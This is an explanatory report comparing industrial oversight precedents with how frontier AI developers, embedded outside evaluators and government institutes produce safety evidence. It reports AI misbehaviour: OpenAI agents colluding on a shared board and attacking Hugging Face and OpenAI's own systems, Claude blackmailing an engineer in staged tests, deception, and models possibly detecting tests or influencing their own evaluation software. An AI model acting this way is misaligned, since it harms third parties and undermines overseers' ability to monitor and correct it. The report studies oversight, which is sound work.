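A 2007 US law extended registration from the FDA's private files to a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, the sponsor of a covered trial must register it within 21 days after enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within 12 months of collecting the main data. Many studies are exempt, including the earliest trials in people.

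Sponsors missed the second deadline in most of the trials that DeVito and colleagues examined, but many results eventually appear. Among trials of SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials that the law covered, according to *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*. They had done so for only 177 of the other 687 completed trials, or about a quarter. The legal duty probably explains some of the difference, but the two groups also differ in other ways.

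In the same drug class, trials with industry funding were more likely to have posted results than other trials (46% compared with 11%). This may be partly because a company preparing an application has staff for this work, while many universities had no policy on reporting results. An earlier survey cited in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* found that only 35% of academic organisations had one.

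Some researchers have avoided the deadline by leaving finished trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely, according to earlier work cited in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*. Even if no staff chase late entries, a regulator can still learn from a registry that a trial exists.

### Measuring the product from outside

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American laboratory tests for nitrogen oxides because their software detected the tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during them. In a study that cost less than $100,000, researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit group, measured emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that two Volkswagen models emitted many times the legal limit. Regulators followed up with their own tests, and in September 2015 the company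 admitted the deception, which affected about 11 million cars worldwide.

A test that the company had not prepared for helped expose this fraud. An assigned laboratory, a public register or full access to the raw data probably would not have exposed it, because the laboratory readings were genuine and the car behaved differently when tested in the expected way. In Gujarat, auditors booked their visits, so a factory could have run its filters just for that day, which is one reason the back-checkers came unannounced.

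Outside measurement works best when the harm shows up quickly and an outsider can buy or get access to the product. It can't replace a two-year cancer study, and it usually happens after the product is in use.

Continuous monitoring removes the chance to prepare for an expected visit. In Surat, factories installed devices that send live particulate readings to the regulator. The regulator then randomly assigned half of 344 such factories to a market for pollution permits, and J-PAL reports that they polluted 20% to 30% less than the others. Both groups had the monitors, so the trial measured the effect of the market. It does not show what effect the monitors had on their own or how hard they are to tamper with.

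### Penalties and insiders

Gujarat's penalties for false reports were already severe before the experiment. An auditor could lose its certification, but hardly anyone checked the reports, and false ones were routine. Raising a penalty has little effect when the chance of detection is close to zero. DuPont settled over PFOA more than 20 years after the findings it had failed to report.

Insiders can make misleading evidence more likely to be detected, and they may be the only source of information that never appears in test results. No back-check would have found the minutes in which Boeing employees planned to play down MCAS, or the emails in which S&P analysts worried about losing deals. Employees and former employees supplied important evidence about Boeing, S&P and the Industrial Bio-Test laboratory, but mostly to investigators after the damage was done.

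None of this shows how many more people would speak up early if the law protected or paid them. Korea's listed companies have proposed more support for whistleblowers and tougher criminal penalties instead of assigned auditors. That change would also save them audit fees, and no experiment like Gujarat's supports it.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Best evidence | Problem it addresses best | What it can miss | Main cost or weakness |
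|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing who chooses and pays | Gujarat: 80% fewer false passes, with back-checks | Invented results and lenient judgements | A test that is too easy for everyone | Higher fees; mixed results in Korea |
| Registration before testing | Antidepressants: the FDA knew of 23 unpublished trials | Selective disclosure | Tests that nobody runs | Late results and weak enforcement |
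| Raw data for the overseer | Antidepressants: the FDA did not accept 11 trials that journals presented as positive | Misleading analysis | Withheld studies and invented data | Needs expert reviewers with time |
| Penalties and protection for insiders | Individual cases only | Findings that never reach the overseer | Problems that no insider has noticed | Often works too late |

The effects of registration and access to raw data are hard to separate in the antidepressant evidence, because the FDA had both. The pesticide cases suggest that having only one is not enough. EPA had the raw data on chlorpyrifos but apparently accepted the laboratory's averaging, while European officials could not reanalyse the nine pesticide studies missing from companies' dossiers. Good Laboratory Practice partly addresses the remaining problem by making data harder to invent.

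The remedies also suit different products. Back-checks require something to re-measure and enough repetitions to reveal a pattern, so they work better for finished aircraft than for new designs. The FAA's alternate-week comparison, for example, used finished aircraft. For MCAS, requiring Boeing to hand over the simulator result and the detailed hazard analysis would have helped more than adding an independent examiner who had the same documents as the FAA.

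Assigning credit rating agencies to banks would have made it harder for banks to shop for a lenient one, but it would not have corrected the agencies' rating models.

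## Who produces the evidence on AI harms today?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, produce most of the evidence on the harms those models might cause. They design and run most of the tests, keep the records of how people use the models and decide what to publish. Outside evaluators now work within two of these companies, Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT). These evaluators see much more than earlier outsiders did, but both companies can still remove evidence from what the evaluators publish.

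### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it publishes, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full versions for five years.

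New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin in January 2027, largely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive their disclosures.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of its most powerful models. It also agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test each of these models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for an evaluator and found none.

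| Rules | Who runs the tests | Who sees the record | Is outside review required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The public and a state office see summaries; the developer keeps the full record | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The public and a state office see disclosures; the developer keeps the full record | No |
| EU code of practice | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The AI Office sees a detailed report; the public sees a summary at most | Yes, with two exceptions |

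California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a false statement about catastrophic risk. But an official who has only a summary would struggle to spot a false statement unless an employee or outside evaluator pointed it out. The two state laws also concentrate on catastrophes, so they leave out most of the harms AI may already be causing, such as job losses or damage to users' mental health.

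### System cards

Most of what the public learns about a model's safety comes from its system card, the developer's published report on the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. Developers published system cards before any law required them to, and California accepts the cards as a way to meet its disclosure rules.

The developer's staff choose the tests, run most of them and write the system card, which often includes outsiders' results. For example, the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, covers Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage. Apollo, a British evaluator, lists the work on its *Scheming research* page. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides whether to include them.

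Until recently, OpenAI could also control what testers published themselves. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and their results counted as its confidential information if they came from an unreleased model. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several critical reports appeared. It offered to pay every tester, though some declined, and never made payment depend on the results.

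A reader with enough money can rerun some of a system card's tests on the released model, but needs the developer's cooperation to rerun tests of an early version or a version without its safeguards. The reader also can't tell from the card how many tests the developer ran and left out.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 both companies promised outsiders much deeper access, and Anthropic started first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR staff working in Anthropic's offices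 on company equipment. METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can require it to redact sensitive details. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a separate scope for each. METR sets its own priorities in looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to inspection.

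The terms for the other two are more restrictive than the word "embedded" suggests. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact material merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and concludes that the scheme is welcome but falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

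Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce acknowledges that it doesn't have employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will be able to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about that model. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

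| Evaluator and company | What the company can hold back | What the evaluator can reveal about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Testers at OpenAI, 2025 contracts | Anything it does not approve in writing | Nothing without approval; the contract terms were confidential too |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Sensitive non-public information, but not the conclusions | Whether redactions affected the findings |
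| Apollo at OpenAI, 2026 | Confidential evidence; employees' remarks it won't confirm | How redactions and refusals affected the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether this affected the conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The principles it issued in September included time for a company to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a flaw that a criminal could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that a model deceives its users, because the users could protect themselves if they knew.

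The new right to describe refusals and redactions improves on the 2025 contracts, because a reader who learns that OpenAI refused a request can at least give the conclusion less weight.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Access to internal messages matters because, at Boeing and S&P, investigators learned most about the companies' motives from what employees had written to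 one another.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

The first major result of METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a company can remove even when it has no veto. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because if AI systems start to improve their successors very quickly, people may have too little time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour.

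According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining the company's internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

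Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that the redacted information could help other developers go faster. A committee of the British House of Commons then asked to see the redacted evidence. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

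Anthropic's reason may well be genuine, since information that speeds up a rival could also make AI more dangerous. But a company would also want to hide this information for commercial reasons, and a reader can't tell how much each motive contributed. Parliament is in a similar position to a banking supervisor relying on a credit rating, except that the seller did not pay for this assessment.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

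Access to the private documents probably helped it reach that view. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but concealed how close that estimate was to two.

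### What METR could check at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own. OpenAI invited two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually explicit about which of its findings depended on OpenAI.

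The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged messages on a shared board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They based these findings on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and step-by-step reasoning.

METR used the two sets to test whether OpenAI had left anything out. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If a tenth of the messages had come from agents missing from the transcripts, about ten of the 100 searches would have failed. METR concluded that the agents in the transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a better check on selective disclosure than European pesticide reviewers usually have.

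METR could run this check only because it had objected to the first data it received. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. That method would tend to omit agents that used the board without attacking anyone. After METR pointed out the gap in drafts of its report, OpenAI invited the team back twice, extending the visit from two days to six, and provided 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler and broader rule.

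For other facts METR had to rely on OpenAI:

- OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. METR noticed no sign of redaction, but it could not search the company's systems for the originals.
- METR could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had locked the model away from its own researchers too.
- OpenAI collected the messages after agents had gained control of some of its systems. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages, but could not exclude it.
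- OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the system the agents were using. METR's understanding was consistent with this, but it did not investigate closely.

METR could not read all the transcripts in the time available, so it gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. METR saw no case of the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. OpenAI also supplied roughly $400,000 of computing credits for the work.

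The agreed scope left out some of the most important questions. METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the planned fixes would help. It also did not cover later events in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder reported that the kind of full investigation METR recommends would trace the causes to particular training runs and could take weeks or months.

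OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them word for word. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

METR, which had declined payment, also admitted to a different pressure. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in after the next incident, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be tactful if the company can choose not to invite it back.

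Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have accepted a similar arrangement before anything went wrong. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Users in mental distress

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages equal roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

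Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce either number. The company holds the conversations, wrote the definitions and built the software that searched for matches. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the conversations, but a trusted outsider could still check a sample on OpenAI's premises.

A check would be valuable because rare conditions are hard to count. If the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in every 2,000, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms among 800 million users, enough to account for most of the psychosis and mania estimate. If it instead missed half of the real cases, the true number would be twice the estimate. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result considerably.

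The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress. Among 800 million people, many will be unwell for other reasons, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are unwell. To study the cause, researchers would need to follow people over time or compare similar people who used ChatGPT differently.

When OpenAI published the figures, it also reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable answers in these sensitive areas, judged against standards it had developed with clinicians. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so even an honest grader has a lot of discretion. Outsiders can test the released model with their own questions, but they can't tell how often real users in distress get a bad answer.

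### Jobs

Job losses are easier for outsiders to study, because employers, payroll companies and governments keep their own records. But outsiders lack data on who uses AI and for what. Anthropic has published some of this data since February 2025 in its Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by work task. In September 2025 it reported that the share of conversations in which users handed Claude a complete task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months.

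Anthropic releases the data behind its Economic Index, so economists can recalculate the totals and combine them with other sources. They can't check how Claude itself sorted the underlying conversations into tasks, because the conversations are private. The index also covers only one company's users, and it measures the tasks people give to Claude rather than job losses.

Outside researchers have nonetheless made good use of Anthropic's data. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University combined it with records from ADP, a large payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The decline was concentrated in occupations where Anthropic's data suggested that people used AI to automate work rather than to help with it. A few weeks later, researchers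 at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution used government survey data and found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole. Neither team relied on AI companies for its employment data. Both findings can be true, since young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce.

We can be less confident about research that a company does not release. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish economic research that reflected badly on AI. When Tom Cunningham, an economist on its economic research team, left that September, he described in a parting message to colleagues a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI disputed the account and pointed to the wider scope of its economic work.

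Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the published papers. They would need a list of the projects that OpenAI's economists began, and neither state law requires one.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, regularly publishes comparisons of its crash record with that of human drivers. Its researchers reported in a 2025 journal article that the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads.

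Outsiders can check more of this evidence than of any other company evidence described here. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and publishes the reports. Waymo provides downloadable lists of its crashes and its mileage by city, and the figures for human drivers come largely from public police records. A statistician can therefore redo the calculation with different assumptions. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, so Waymo adjusts their figures upwards. This adjustment is the most contestable assumption, but it matters much less for serious injuries, which are harder to leave out of police records.

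Outsiders mostly have to trust Waymo on how many miles its cars drive and whether its list of crashes is complete. Insurance claims offer a partial check, because an injured person has a good reason to file one whether or not Waymo reports the crash. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers. Waymo staff helped write the study but did not control who filed claims.

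A crash record also omits dangerous driving that hurts no one. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its own buses to document at least 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus. NHTSA was already investigating, and Waymo recalled its software that December.

The quality of the reports that NHTSA collects depends on how candid companies are, as the Cruise case shows. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. In its first written reports to NHTSA, Cruise described the collision but left out the dragging.

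Cruise's report could have described the first impact accurately and still misled readers, because it left out the dragging, the part that most concerned the car's software. NHTSA learned of the dragging because there was a video. Cruise had tried to play it at meetings with officials the day after the crash, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and the Cruise employees present did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024 it also admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

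### Unfavourable findings from the developers themselves

AI developers do publish evidence against their own products. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version because of how readily it deceived people. The card also described a staged test in which the finished model tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o3 and o4-mini models gave false answers to 33% and 48% of questions in a test about people, compared with 16% for an older model.

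That summer the two companies also tested each other's models and published the results. VentureBeat reported that in tests Anthropic had designed, OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4, meaning that it behaved more as its developers intended. A company that chooses the test and the wording would normally be expected to come out ahead of its rival. OpenAI also worked with the MIT Media Lab on a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, which found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it, but did not establish that heavy use caused the loneliness.

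Evidence that a company publishes against its own interest usually deserves extra weight, but less so if the company also benefits from publishing it. A frightening result can make a model look powerful and the company that publishes it look responsible, so the blackmail test was not purely against Anthropic's interest. OpenAI had no obvious benefit from reporting that its newer models invented more facts.

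## How well do the three precedents fit AI companies?

The precedents predict many of the weaknesses in AI companies' evidence, but none of them involved a product that helped to run its own safety tests, as AI models now do. They also fit some problems better than others. The Boeing case shows what can happen when a product changes after its assessment, and the credit ratings show the danger of forecasting from a short history that happened to be favorable. The toxicity studies are most useful where a company decides what its own test results mean.

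### Employees with two masters

Boeing's authorized representatives acted for the FAA while Boeing paid them. AI developers have no such employees because no American or European regulator approves frontier models before release, so there is nothing to delegate. According to the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company's specialist teams tested the model, another internal team criticised their report, and the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided what level of protection the model needed.

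All these people answered only to Anthropic. The Boeing analogy therefore fails here, and the difference should worry an overseer, because the FAA could at least have required its representatives at Boeing to report what they knew.

Divided loyalty is easier to find in the US government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since been renamed. Its parent agency, NIST, describes its duties on a page titled with the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center is to evaluate dangerous capabilities under voluntary agreements with developers. It is also to serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An office with both jobs may find it awkward to publish bad news about an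 American model.

### Changes after the assessment

Boeing strengthened MCAS without redoing the failure analysis, and AI developers change their products much more often than aircraft makers do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it and people find new uses for it. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI and would gain from more auditing, but their warning is hard to dispute.

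Developers do retest each new model, the step Boeing skipped. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several versions from different stages of training and based its assessment of dangerous abilities on the highest scores any of them got.

The safeguards around a model seem more likely to stop matching their description. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and revised the system card two days later. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the earlier text had described an initial version of one set of safeguards. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifier software that screens requests for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it changed its past risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, according to a blogger's reading of the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).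 The 737 MAX's AOA Disagree alert is a close parallel, because everyone also relied for a time on a protection that did not fully work.

### Governments' technical insight

The FAA probably lost technical insight as it delegated more work. Governments started with little insight into frontier AI, so they have had to recruit people who have it, and Britain has done this much better than the United States.

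Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute clearly understand the AI models they test. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its parent department, DSIT, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and its staff needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

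The institute's staff still see less than they would need for a full assessment. It has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell it how they train their models. FAA specialists who received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment had a similar problem. Pay is another constraint. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

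| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Increase | £120 million extra, announced in October 2026 | To $28 million in 2027, if Congress agrees |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies |
| Publication | Some findings; it keeps many private | Largely halted in 2026 |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the American budget and the ratio used to calculate the British one. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the British increase, and NIST (2026) set out the American request.

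IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the US centre needs $84 million a year for the tasks the government has given it, so even $28 million would cover a third of that. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, puts the figure close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of its budget to this work as Britain does.

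AI companies don't publish safety budgets that could be compared directly with the US centre's, but the cost of one investigation suggests the size of the gap. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 of computing credits to study the July attack on Hugging Face. The US centre's whole annual budget is only about 25 times that amount. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) adds that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector.

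The US centre has other problems besides money. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In June, after reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings, Republican senator Budd asked the White House to let its research appear where possible (Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The centre still published an assessment of a Chinese model that month, according to its website. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited another news site. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

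The Boeing precedent therefore fits the American centre well and the British institute only partly. But the most capable models come mainly from American companies, and Britain can't compel those companies to do anything.

### Examiners whom the company invites

The credit-rating precedent suggests that an examiner chosen by the company will be lenient. METR, which Anthropic chose, has not been lenient so far. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this. In another review, METR (2026) agreed that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by pursuing its own aims, but faulted parts of the argument and suspected that similar worrying behaviour remained undetected.

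This is evidence against the prediction, but the conditions that corrupted credit ratings are mostly still absent. METR does not depend on fees from the companies. Anthropic could also keep selling Claude whatever METR concluded, whereas a bank could not sell a security as AAA without that rating. A company that doesn't need a pass can more easily accept a strict examiner. If laws or customers start to require a pass, companies will have more reason to look for lenient examiners, and new firms will have a reason to compete for their business. Brundage and colleagues already want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

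### A short record without disasters

Credit ratings also show how limited experience can create false confidence. The agencies' models relied on data from years of rising house prices. AI developers similarly have only a few years of experience with highly capable models, none of which has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that California's law describes.

A clean record of this length is weak evidence of safety. If companies had released 30 frontier models, and each release carried a 5% chance of a catastrophe, there would still be a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that none had happened. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be, just as falling house prices made many loans fail together. Copies of an AI model share the same faults, and in the July incident about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined a single attack.

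Anthropic has begun to change its risk ratings as real incidents accumulate. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, including some of its own. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, when a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that nobody had detected this at the time.

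Events that Anthropic had not anticipated forced it to revise its earlier assessments, as happened to the rating agencies with the mass downgrades of 2007. Anthropic did better than the agencies in one respect, because it revised its view of models it was already using and selling, while Moody's and S&P did not retest old securities with their stricter new rating models.

### Missing tests and movable thresholds

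The toxicity data precedent suggests that some unfavourable tests will never reach the overseer. It is reasonable to suspect the same of AI, but outsiders can't yet test this. Mie and Rudén found nine missing pesticide studies by comparing European files with American ones. Someone may eventually be able to do a similar check for AI by comparing the detailed reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office with their summaries for California.

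Until then, readers have to decide how much good faith to assume. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August document more candid than expected and was moderately reassured, presuming that Anthropic had not left out the worst without saying so. The disclosures make that presumption more plausible but can't confirm it, because a company could volunteer several embarrassing facts and still withhold a worse one.

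There is better evidence of a related problem, that companies have wide discretion in deciding what a bad result means. Anthropic had set thresholds on benchmark tasks to help rule out that a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. When Opus 4.6 roughly reached them, Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the whole job with the supporting software that would be available soon, though some thought that sufficiently powerful software might already bring it close to doing so.

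This resembles what the pesticide laboratories did when they explained away effects in their rats, but with important differences. The thresholds were early warnings, and a model can do well on short tasks without being able to do a researcher's job. Anthropic also published the awkward result and prepared an extra report on the risk of sabotage. Still, it decided how to interpret the result after seeing it, using the opinions of people with a stake in the company.

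An EPA reviewer could object when Bayer used the wrong strain of rat because EPA had asked for a particular one. AI testing has few settled standards of this kind. The choice of supporting software, called a scaffold, can affect an AI test's results as much as the strain of rat can affect a toxicity study's. In one automated test, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one, so a company that tried only the standard one would have reported less than half the performance the model could achieve. Companies can also test for the same danger in different ways, which makes their claims hard to compare.

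The precedents are least helpful for harms spread thinly across society. Investigators could find the sensor that started each MAX crash, but if chatbots make many people slightly more isolated or shift their political opinions, there may be no event to investigate and no single product to blame. These harms are also largely outside the work of the US centre, which concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

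### When AI models help to assess AI

Unlike an aircraft, an AI model can help to write its own hazard assessment. Volkswagen's diesel cars come closest to the AI case, because their software detected a test and changed the result, and an AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test. But people still ran the laboratory, read the instruments and wrote the report on the cars, whereas AI models can now take part in each of these steps.

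For example, Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September. To judge the model's character, it relied partly on an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model invents situations and plays the people in them, the model under test responds, and an AI model scores the transcripts. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. The card has a section on the audit's potential blind spots and another headed "Claude's review of this assessment".

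A model can also work on the software used to test it. Anthropic disclosed in February that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated Opus 4.6, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. It warned that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it, and that hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

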